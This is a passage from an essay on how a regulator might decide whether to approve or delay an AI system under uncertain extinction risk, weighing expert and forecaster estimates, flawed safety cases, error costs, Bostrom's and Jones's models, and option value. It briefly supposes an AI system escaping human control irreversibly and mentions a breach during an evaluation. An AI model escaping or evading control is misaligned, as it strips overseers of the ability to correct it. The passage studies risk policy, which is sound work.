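Using only one or two premises isn't obviously better, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a three-premise version, which also gave about 5%, but admits to being used to thinking in terms of six. Low and high estimates for the six premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Even the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%.

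Carlsmith also has doubts about the whole picture. It seems like "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future are usually wrong. Another reason for doubt is that most of Carlsmith's friends and colleagues worry about AI.

This number is too unstable to base a decision on, but the regulator can still use the premises to find out where people disagree. Someone who accepts the argument's structure and arrives at 0.5% must have lowered the probability of one premise by a factor of ten, or of several premises by smaller factors. The regulator can ask which premises they lowered and what evidence would change their mind.

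### Asking experts and forecasters

Prominent researchers often give a single figure for the chance that AI causes human extinction. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The same month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific and lend authority to claims with no data behind them. Whatever their reasons, two people who chose to work on AI safety are also a poor sample of informed opinion.

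The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more careful attempt to collect such judgments. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) forecast threats to humanity. They deliberated in four stages and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting each other's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 were far apart.

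| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. Recruitment may also have contributed to the gap. Among the experts, 42% had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

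The format of a question can affect people's probability estimates even more than who they are. When the organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% if they asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million if they asked for it in the form "1 in X". Professionals are probably less sensitive to the format, but a regulator should still ask for the same estimate in both forms.

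The regulator also has to check what event people are forecasting. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger distinguishes extinction from a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The superforecasters' median for such an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 2%, more than five times their figure for extinction. Humans could also permanently lose control of AI without either event happening.

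### Scoring the forecasters

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with 8.6% from experts. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

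The results remove a reason for preferring the superforecasters' estimate, but they give little reason to prefer the experts' 3%. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were further from the truth. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts simply expect more from technology, and this happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate. Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with anyone's estimates of long-run risk.

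Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a similar result from a survey of people who are more worried. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, from AI that matches humans. The respondents' median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Fear of catastrophe evidently doesn't prevent people from predicting next year's models well, but that is a different skill from predicting whether someone will lose control of a much stronger model.

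The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast. This is a reason to prefer a panel's forecast to a famous scientist's. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that pooling forecasts helps with estimating extinction risk, because it doesn't remove a bias that most forecasters share.

### Later surveys

The worry persists in larger samples. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart) reports a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers from late 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

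The tournament's organisers now run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's experts and superforecasters have come to expect faster AI progress. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both groups raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. The two groups now roughly agree on timing. Assuming that AI able to outperform skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. If the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate in 2022 depended on slow progress, that reason for it is now weaker.

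In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The developer wants to move towards that scenario, so the regulator should probably give more weight to the 10% estimate. Participants also disagreed about how people would respond to warnings. Some thought a catastrophe of that size unlikely because smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective measures first.

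A forecast of the risk may be low partly because forecasters expect regulators to act. If the regulator then cites the forecast as a reason not to act, it removes part of the basis for the forecast. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the same point about asteroids. If people were sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk of extinction from asteroids would be close to zero, but this would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. The regulator should therefore ask forecasters for two probabilities, one if it approves the system at once and one if it takes precautions.

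### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on any of these estimates. They argue that forecasters have no reference class of similar past events and no theory from which to deduce the risk, whereas astronomers can partly deduce the risk from asteroids. The tournament participants' written arguments contain the same sort of speculation about superintelligent AI that anyone might offer. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, or to companies using such forecasts privately.

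A forecaster who can't show a method might still point to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is clearly better, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that F's record looks better.

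There are two common ways to score forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. F can do better than G only on events with a true probability below ε, which are a fraction ε of all events. On those events, F's average advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage is about ε² (one part in ten thousand) under the logarithmic score and ε³ (one part in a million) under the Brier score.

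Chance affects the scores far more than this. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/*N*). To reveal F's advantage, *N* has to be large enough to make that deviation much smaller than the advantage. This takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score.

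The numbers are this large only if F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on the 99% where they agree, so luck on those questions wouldn't affect the comparison. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, or roughly 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such overestimates empirically undetectable.

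Their practical conclusion still mostly holds. Nobody has a thousand settled questions resembling AI catastrophe to test forecasters on, and someone who is good at forecasting bank failures or plane crashes may still be badly wrong about AI.

They also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting attracts people who worry about existential risk. In parts of the AI safety community, they say, a high estimate has become a way to signal commitment. They acknowledge reasons why estimates might be too low, but find these less persuasive, and leave them aside because it is up to the advocates of restrictions to justify their numbers. In their view, a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

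### Why doubt doesn't favour approval

Another commenter on the essay replies that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), but if nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they know that restrictions would raise it. They also advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter agrees but thinks the policies should also help if the risk is high.

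*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. It points out that the engineers, like people assessing AI risk, had no large statistical trials to draw on. They had rough and contested judgments, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing is also a choice, so nobody can avoid relying on such judgments.

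The regulator is in the same position. In the running example, delay has a higher expected value than going ahead once the probability of danger exceeds about 1%, a threshold that depends on how bad each of the two errors would be. A regulator that accepts the values in the table and approves the system at once is therefore acting as if the probability were below about 1%, even if it refuses to name a number.

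The regulator could still reject expected value as a rule, or treat restrictions imposed on contested grounds as a serious drawback in themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy is a reason to consider both. But these are claims about rules and values, so they don't make the danger less probable. Anyone who wants the regulator to approve the system on those grounds should say how serious the drawback is, or which rule should replace expected value.

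### Working with a range

An honest adviser might therefore tell the regulator that the probability is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. A range like this can reflect one person's uncertainty, disagreement between people, or both, and a panel's median shows neither. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual experts' uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts across all its questions.

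If the adviser can say how plausible each part of the range is, the regulator can take a weighted average. For example, if 0.01%, 0.1% and 3% seem equally plausible, the median is 0.1% but the mean is about 1%. The mean is the right input for an expected-value calculation, even if it poorly describes what the adviser believes. This partly answers another of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints, that scoring rules encourage uncertain forecasters to report the mean of their range when their "true belief" might be closer to the median.

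If nobody can assign such weights, the regulator should check whether the range includes the threshold for delay. A range of 2% to 20% is entirely above the threshold, so the regulator can choose between delay and immediate approval without narrowing it. A range of 0.1% to 10% includes the threshold, so the regulator may need a decision rule made for disputed probabilities.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

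Developers may offer the regulator a much smaller number. Suppose their engineers submit a detailed safety case which concludes that the chance of escape is one in a million. Ord and colleagues point out that a calculation like this gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

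In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's own figure. Almost all of the risk therefore comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

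The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny given to top journals, and many flawed papers escape retraction. One safety argument for a particle collider took about 30 steps to bound the risk at two in a billion per year. Even if each step had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument was about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

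Safety cases for AI rest on much less settled science than particle physics. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the engineers' argument is seriously flawed, and would go back to a 3% probability of danger if it were. The overall probability of danger is then about 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the engineers' figure of one in a million but still below the threshold for delay. Delay would be justified if the probability of danger given a flaw were above about 10%.

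The developer can reduce this leftover risk with a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Physicists did this for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. In case that was wrong, they also argued that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still see. An AI developer might combine evidence that the model has no harmful goals with separate evidence that its safeguards would work even if it had them.

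This kind of error matters much less for moderate estimates, because adding one in a hundred thousand to 10% barely changes it. Accounting for the error lowers very high estimates. If there is a 10% chance that Yudkowsky's 99.5% estimate rests on a flawed argument, and the right figure in that case would be 3%, the estimate falls to about 90%.

### What 3% and 0.38% imply for the regulator

The tournament's two medians serve here only as examples of what informed people might believe, because they don't directly estimate *p*, the probability that this particular system is dangerous. They cover every AI system built before 2100, so they are too high for any single system. In another respect they are too low, because they cover only extinction, and a system could escape human control irreversibly without killing everyone. They also already account for whatever precautions the forecasters expected.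 Nobody knows how far these errors offset each other.

| Probability of danger | Expected value of going ahead now | Expected value of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, the AI experts' median | 67 | 77 |
| 0.38%, the superforecasters' median | 96 | 93 |

The regulator should delay if it starts from 3% and approve the system at once if it starts from 0.38%. Nothing else in the example differs, so the starting probability decides the case. If the regulator gives both figures equal weight, the average is 1.7% and it should delay. If it mostly trusts the superforecasters, it should still delay as long as it gives the AI experts' 3% a weight of at least 24%.

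## Compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a missed one

The 1% threshold for delay comes from the values in the regulator's table, so two people who agree on the probability of danger can still disagree about what to do if they disagree about how bad each error would be.

### Deriving the thresholds

If the system is safe, a year's delay is a false alarm. It costs 5, because the value falls from 100 to 95. If the system is dangerous, going ahead is a missed alarm, and delay would have saved 500 on average by cutting the expected loss from 1,000 to 500. The two options are equally good when these amounts balance, each weighted by its probability:

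5(1 − *p*) = 500*p*, so *p* = 5/505, or about 1%.

Compared with going ahead, never building the system gives up 100 if it is safe and saves 1,000 if it is dangerous, so the break-even probability of danger is 100/1,100, or about 9%. Compared with delay, never building gives up 95 if the system is safe and saves 500 if it is dangerous, so it is better only if the probability of danger is above 95/595, or about 16%. In each case, the break-even probability is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of the two errors.

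The regulator should therefore approve the system below 1%, delay between 1% and 16%, and refuse permanently above 16%. At 3%, delay is still the better choice even though it is a false alarm 97 times in 100. The 9% threshold matters only if delay is unavailable. Between 9% and 16%, building the system today is worse than never building it, but delaying is better than either because a year of research would catch half the dangers and keep most of the benefit.

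Doctors face a similar choice. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer's single threshold for treatment became two when they added the option of a diagnostic test. Below the lower threshold, the doctor rules out the disease without a test. Above the upper one, the doctor treats without a test, and between the two, the doctor tests first. The regulator's 9% threshold splits into 1% and 16% in the same way, with research as the test and refusal as the treatment.

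The thresholds also vary with the treatment. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out, doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy, because it is so toxic.

### Changing the values tenfold

People will dispute the numbers in the table, so it helps to see how far the thresholds move when one of those numbers changes a lot.

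| Change to the example | Delay beats going ahead above | Never building beats going ahead above | Never building beats delay above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 9.1% | 16% |
| Harm ten times larger, or benefit ten times smaller | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Harm ten times smaller, or benefit ten times larger | 9.1% | 50% | 66% |
| Research catches 5% of dangerous systems instead of 50% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
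| Research catches every dangerous system | 0.5% | 9.1% | Never |

In the second and third rows, the assumed loss from delay is always 5% of the benefit. Multiplying the harm by ten then has the same effect as dividing the benefit by ten, because only their ratio matters.

These changes can overturn every decision the regulator has reached. If the harm is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the superforecasters' 0.38% justifies delay, and the AI experts' 3% justifies never building. If the harm is only 100, the regulator should approve the system at either probability.

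The share of dangerous systems that research catches during a delay can't rise tenfold, because it can't exceed 100%. If it falls tenfold, to 5%, the three thresholds meet. Delay then catches 5% of the dangers and gives up 5% of the benefit, so it is worth exactly 95% of going ahead, whatever the probability of danger, and is never the best option. Delay can be the best option only if the share of dangers it catches is larger than the share of the benefit it gives up.

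A terrible outcome therefore lowers the proof needed for precautions that do little harm, such as delay, much more than the proof needed for a permanent ban. With the original values, a probability of 1% is enough to justify delay, but a ban requires 16%. Arguing that the catastrophe would be so bad that weak evidence is enough may therefore justify delay without justifying a ban.

All this depends on delay causing only small losses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. In one scenario, the developer does safety research first and then follows its original development path some months late. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and the probability of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. If safety research is more productive,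 the smallest loss to customers under a policy of this kind is 4.1%. The 75% comes from a forecasting group's worked example, so the scenario can't show that delay would work. But it suggests that a 5% loss from a year's delay is the right order of magnitude.

### When success is worth more than survival

In the regulator's table, the catastrophe is ten times as bad as success is good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a case in which success matters far more. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have risky surgery, which he thinks is a better comparison than the one some writers make to Russian roulette. The patient could die on the operating table, but will die fairly soon without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent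 system that shared human aims might cure most of what kills them.

In this argument, Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Philosophers call this a person-affecting perspective, in contrast to an impersonal one, in which people who may come to exist also count. He leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

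(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This is the regulator's formula with different values. People lose 1,360 years of life from a false alarm and 40 from a missed one, so the break-even probability, which is the highest acceptable risk, is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. It falls to 33% if people would gain only 20 years from success, and to about 44% if they would live 1,400 years but care 3% less about each successive year.

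The result also depends heavily on treating the choice as one between launching now and never launching. A regulator who refuses one developer's system hasn't necessarily given up the benefits of a later one. If refusing this launch meant that a safe system arrived ten years later, people now alive could expect about 1,100 more years of life on Bostrom's assumptions, and launching today would be better only if the risk were below about 21%.

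In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also models when to launch. Each year of waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, but some people die before the launch and miss its benefits. It is best to launch roughly when another year of research would reduce the risk by less than the share of people who would die that year. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait in his model is 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%, about eight months for 20%, and zero for 5%. In the first two cases, the risk at launch is still about 19%.

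The model's estimate of deaths from a short delay is probably too high. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year from the start, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people now alive will die decades from now. Suppose the risk is 3% and a year of research would halve it. That reduction of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than the model's yearly death rate but larger than the actual one. So even a regulator who cares only about people now alive, and expects them to live for 1,400 years, might have reason to wait a year.

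Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that developers should move quickly until they have a sufficiently capable system, then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it fully, because safety researchers will learn most from studying the system itself. This assumes that people can safely hold such a system while they study it. The experts who advise the regulator doubt this, and the Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation.

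### Objections to the surgery comparison

In a footnote, Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected share of people who die. Suppose someone offered to kill 97% of humanity and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, which is more than 40, so under the formula we should accept. Almost everyone would find the offer monstrous, and it is hard to see why a 97% chance of killing everyone is better.

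One could answer that killing people is worse than letting a dangerous technology go ahead, or that in the gamble everyone shares the same fate. These may be real moral differences, but the formula includes neither, so anyone who relies on them has accepted that average life expectancy can't settle the question. The gamble is also worse than the massacre in one respect, because it would leave nobody alive if it failed, while about 240 million people would survive the massacre to have children and rebuild.

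One objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Including them can greatly lower the highest acceptable risk. Suppose that, barring extinction, humanity would continue for *F* years at its present size, with or without superintelligence, and that each future year of life counts as much as a present one. Extinction would then also eliminate about *F* years of future life for each person now alive, and the highest acceptable risk would become 1,360/(1,400 + *F*). If *F* is 12,000 years, that is about 10%. If it is 135,000 years, it is about 1%. Superintelligence might improve future lives too, which would raise these figures. Still, for someone who gives future people even modest weight, the highest acceptable risk will be far below 97%.

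In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström adds that the argument ignores what people living now want. Many of them care about what happens to humanity after they die. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, and concludes that concern for grandchildren and concern for grandparents roughly cancel out, but this covers only relatives who are already alive. Häggström doubts that most ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

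Häggström also thinks that nobody should take such a gamble without informed consent. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but to Häggström, consent from a solid majority of the world's population seems a reasonable minimum. The surgery comparison counts against Bostrom's conclusion here, because surgeons ask the patient first. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ, with the old and the sick gaining most from an early launch, but doesn't discuss who should decide.

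Häggström expects Bostrom to answer that these are only the implications of one moral view. He calls that answer a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone retreats to a modest claim when challenged while readers remember the bold one. The charge is only partly fair, because Bostrom's subtitle mentions existing people and he writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. However, he also writes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy. A regulator should treat the 97% as a result of one set of values and shouldn't use it as a limit on acceptable risk.

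### How much extra wealth is worth

Bostrom's result comes almost entirely from longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) first considers AI that mainly makes people richer. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1% for illustration and chose the growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

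In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. Using the AI for another year raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of losing something worth six times consumption, which is an expected loss of 6% of consumption. At first, then, the gain is larger than the expected loss. As people get richer, however, they value a year of life more highly relative to consumption. They should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

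How soon that happens depends on a parameter, γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. With γ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is about 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't start at all, even with γ at 1.

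Jones's second model is closer to the regulator's decision, because the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and a halved death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption justifies little risk because, when γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good wealth can make a year of life. With γ at 2, a year of life has a value of 6 today on Jones's scale and could never rise above 7, however rich people became. A jump from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

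This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. Jones points out that a lower death rate is measured in the same units as extinction risk, so people can trade one directly against the other. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise to more than a quarter even with γ at 3. Jones is therefore closer to Bostrom than the low figures suggest. The regulator should ask whether the developer's system is likely to lengthen lives or only to make people richer.

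Jones notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1, and finds it unappealing that lower values imply any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of scenarios. If nobody can reduce the extinction risk to zero, a planner acting for humanity may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all, unless there is no limit to how much better wealth can make life.

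Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk in Jones's model. If AI only makes people richer, more weight lowers the acceptable risk, eventually to zero. If AI also makes people live longer, more weight can raise it above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. Jones adds that, in the model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

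The case for cheaper precautions depends much less on these choices. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. Money can remove only part of the risk, so the sensible amount to spend is smaller. Still, in most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of national output every year is worthwhile even without counting future generations. It isn't worthwhile when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it.

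Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general. They add that a prominent argument from the interests of future generations goes too far, because it would also justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive today. Advocates of modest precautions therefore don't need to appeal to the interests of distant generations, though advocates of a permanent ban usually do.

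### What precaution can cost

So far the only downside of delay considered here has been a slightly less valuable system. But precaution can also do harm, some of it irreversible. People who would have been cured without the delay may die. Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. An exemption for national security might move it into the military, where there is less public oversight and a greater danger that a few people use AI to seize power. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more abruptly when the pause ends.

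A temporary pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer. Each time, they may also be neither very old nor very sick, and so have the least to lose by waiting.

Even a small chance of such effects can matter more than the direct cost of delay, as the running example shows.

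| Assumption about the year of delay | Delay beats going ahead above |
|---|---|
| No side effects | 1.0% |
| A 10% chance that the delay becomes permanent | 2.6% |
| A 1% chance that a careless rival takes the lead and causes the catastrophe | 3.1% |
| If the developer cancels a dangerous system, an 80% chance that a rival builds it anyway | 4.8% |

A 3% probability no longer justifies delay under either assumption about rivals. But research that exposes a danger might also persuade the rival to stop, so the last row may be too pessimistic. The size of the developer's lead also matters. Gan caps the delay at 12 months, based on an estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

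A badly run precaution can have these costs without making anyone safer. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a government limiting each company to an existential risk of less than 1% per month, but warns that such a rule may be hard to carry out competently. A company right at that limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year, which is above the 9% at which the regulator would rather have no system at all. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports slowing the riskiest AI research but expresses uncertainty about whether the benefits outweigh the downsides, because governments might regulate counterproductively.

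Restrictions on liberty are the hardest cost to put in the table. A year's hold on one company restricts few people, but a lasting worldwide ban would restrict many more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on research as well as on computing power, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for fewer chips. The limits are intended to have little effect on other fields, though they might have to be fairly broad within AI. Many people would say that banning research topics is wrong in itself, and would reject weighing that wrong against other things.

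The regulator can often decide without putting an exact number on how bad the restriction is. At 3%, delay is ahead of immediate approval by about 10 points, so the restriction would have to be as bad as losing a tenth of the value of a safe system to change the decision. Most people could probably say whether making one company wait a year is that bad. A permanent ban would be much harder to judge, because it lasts indefinitely and someone has to enforce it everywhere.

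### Counting only one of the errors

Advocates on both sides often count the harm from one error and leave out the harm from the other. The comparison with Russian roulette leaves out what a false alarm would sacrifice, because a person who pulls the trigger gains almost nothing by surviving. A developer who tells the regulator only how many patients will die during a year's delay leaves out the harm if the risk is real. Bostrom uses similar figures about deaths but also counts the chance that the launch kills everyone.

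To spot the omission, the regulator can write down what happens in four cases: it approves a safe system, approves a dangerous one, takes precautions with a safe one, or takes precautions with a dangerous one. A one-sided argument usually leaves out one case or treats the harm in it as negligible. For example, someone may say that a pause does no harm because the technology will still be there afterwards, or that engineers would simply switch off a dangerous system. Either claim could be true, but both need evidence.

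It also helps to ask the advocate what probability of danger would change their mind. Anyone who has considered both errors can give at least a rough answer. Someone who has considered only the catastrophe will want precaution at any probability above zero, while someone focused only on the lost benefits will want approval unless the danger is certain.

An argument for precaution can reasonably leave out false alarms if the person making it is as sure of catastrophe as Yudkowsky, because on that view precaution would almost never turn out to be unnecessary. Someone who thinks the probability is 3% can't accept the same conclusion without also weighing the harm a false alarm would do.

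## Work out whether waiting would teach anything

At a 3% probability of danger, the running example favours delay mainly because it assumes a year of research would expose half of all dangerous systems. Delay is then worth 77 and immediate approval 67. If the research could never find anything, delay would be worth only 62, because the developer would build the same system a year later with the same chance of catastrophe. The chance to learn therefore adds 15 to the value of delay, which outweighs the roughly 5 lost by waiting.

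### Keeping a choice open

Economists call that 15 an option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The idea comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop a wild area that people may later find was worth more untouched. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the argument in a two-period model that is easy to fill with numbers.

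Suppose a dam would earn 10 in the first period and, with equal probability, either 50 or −30 in the second, which averages 10. A planner who works only with averages values building now at 20 and building later at 10, so builds now. But a planner who will know the true figure by the second period can wait and build only if it is 50. Waiting is then worth 25 on average, which is better than building now. The first planner undervalued waiting by 15 (25 minus 10), and Arrow and Fisher called this correction quasi-option value.

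However, waiting isn't always right. If the dam earned 20 in the first period, building at once would be worth 30 and waiting still only 25. Arrow and Fisher accepted that irreversibility counts against an action without ruling it out. Fisher and Hanemann also warn against treating quasi-option value as a separate benefit when the analysis already allows for learning. The running example allows for learning through the 0.5 chance of exposing a danger, so someone who compares 77 with 67 and then adds a bonus for "keeping our options open" counts the value of learning twice.

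According to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, the correction applies when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. People who argue for pausing AI tend to focus on uncertainty and irreversibility, but the opportunity to learn is most in doubt when a risk cannot be confirmed before harm occurs.

### Two things people can hold back

Someone who says "let's wait until we know more" may want to delay the technology or delay the regulation, which are nearly opposite policies. A regulator that approves the system now and plans to write rules once better evidence arrives can still choose the rules, but it has given up the choice of whether to build the system.

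Option value favours keeping open whichever option would be harder to recover. If the experts are right about the developer's system, that is the option not to build it, because nobody can recall a system that has escaped for good, while the developer can apply again next year after a refusal.

Regulation can be hard to undo too. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) cites the economist Charles Kolstad's observation that people who invest in pollution control can't instantly get rid of the equipment if they learn that the damage is low. An inspection agency or a treaty could outlast its purpose in the same way. If a company can quickly switch off a chatbot, delaying regulation may well keep more choices open than delaying the chatbot.

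### When the prospect of learning favours less caution

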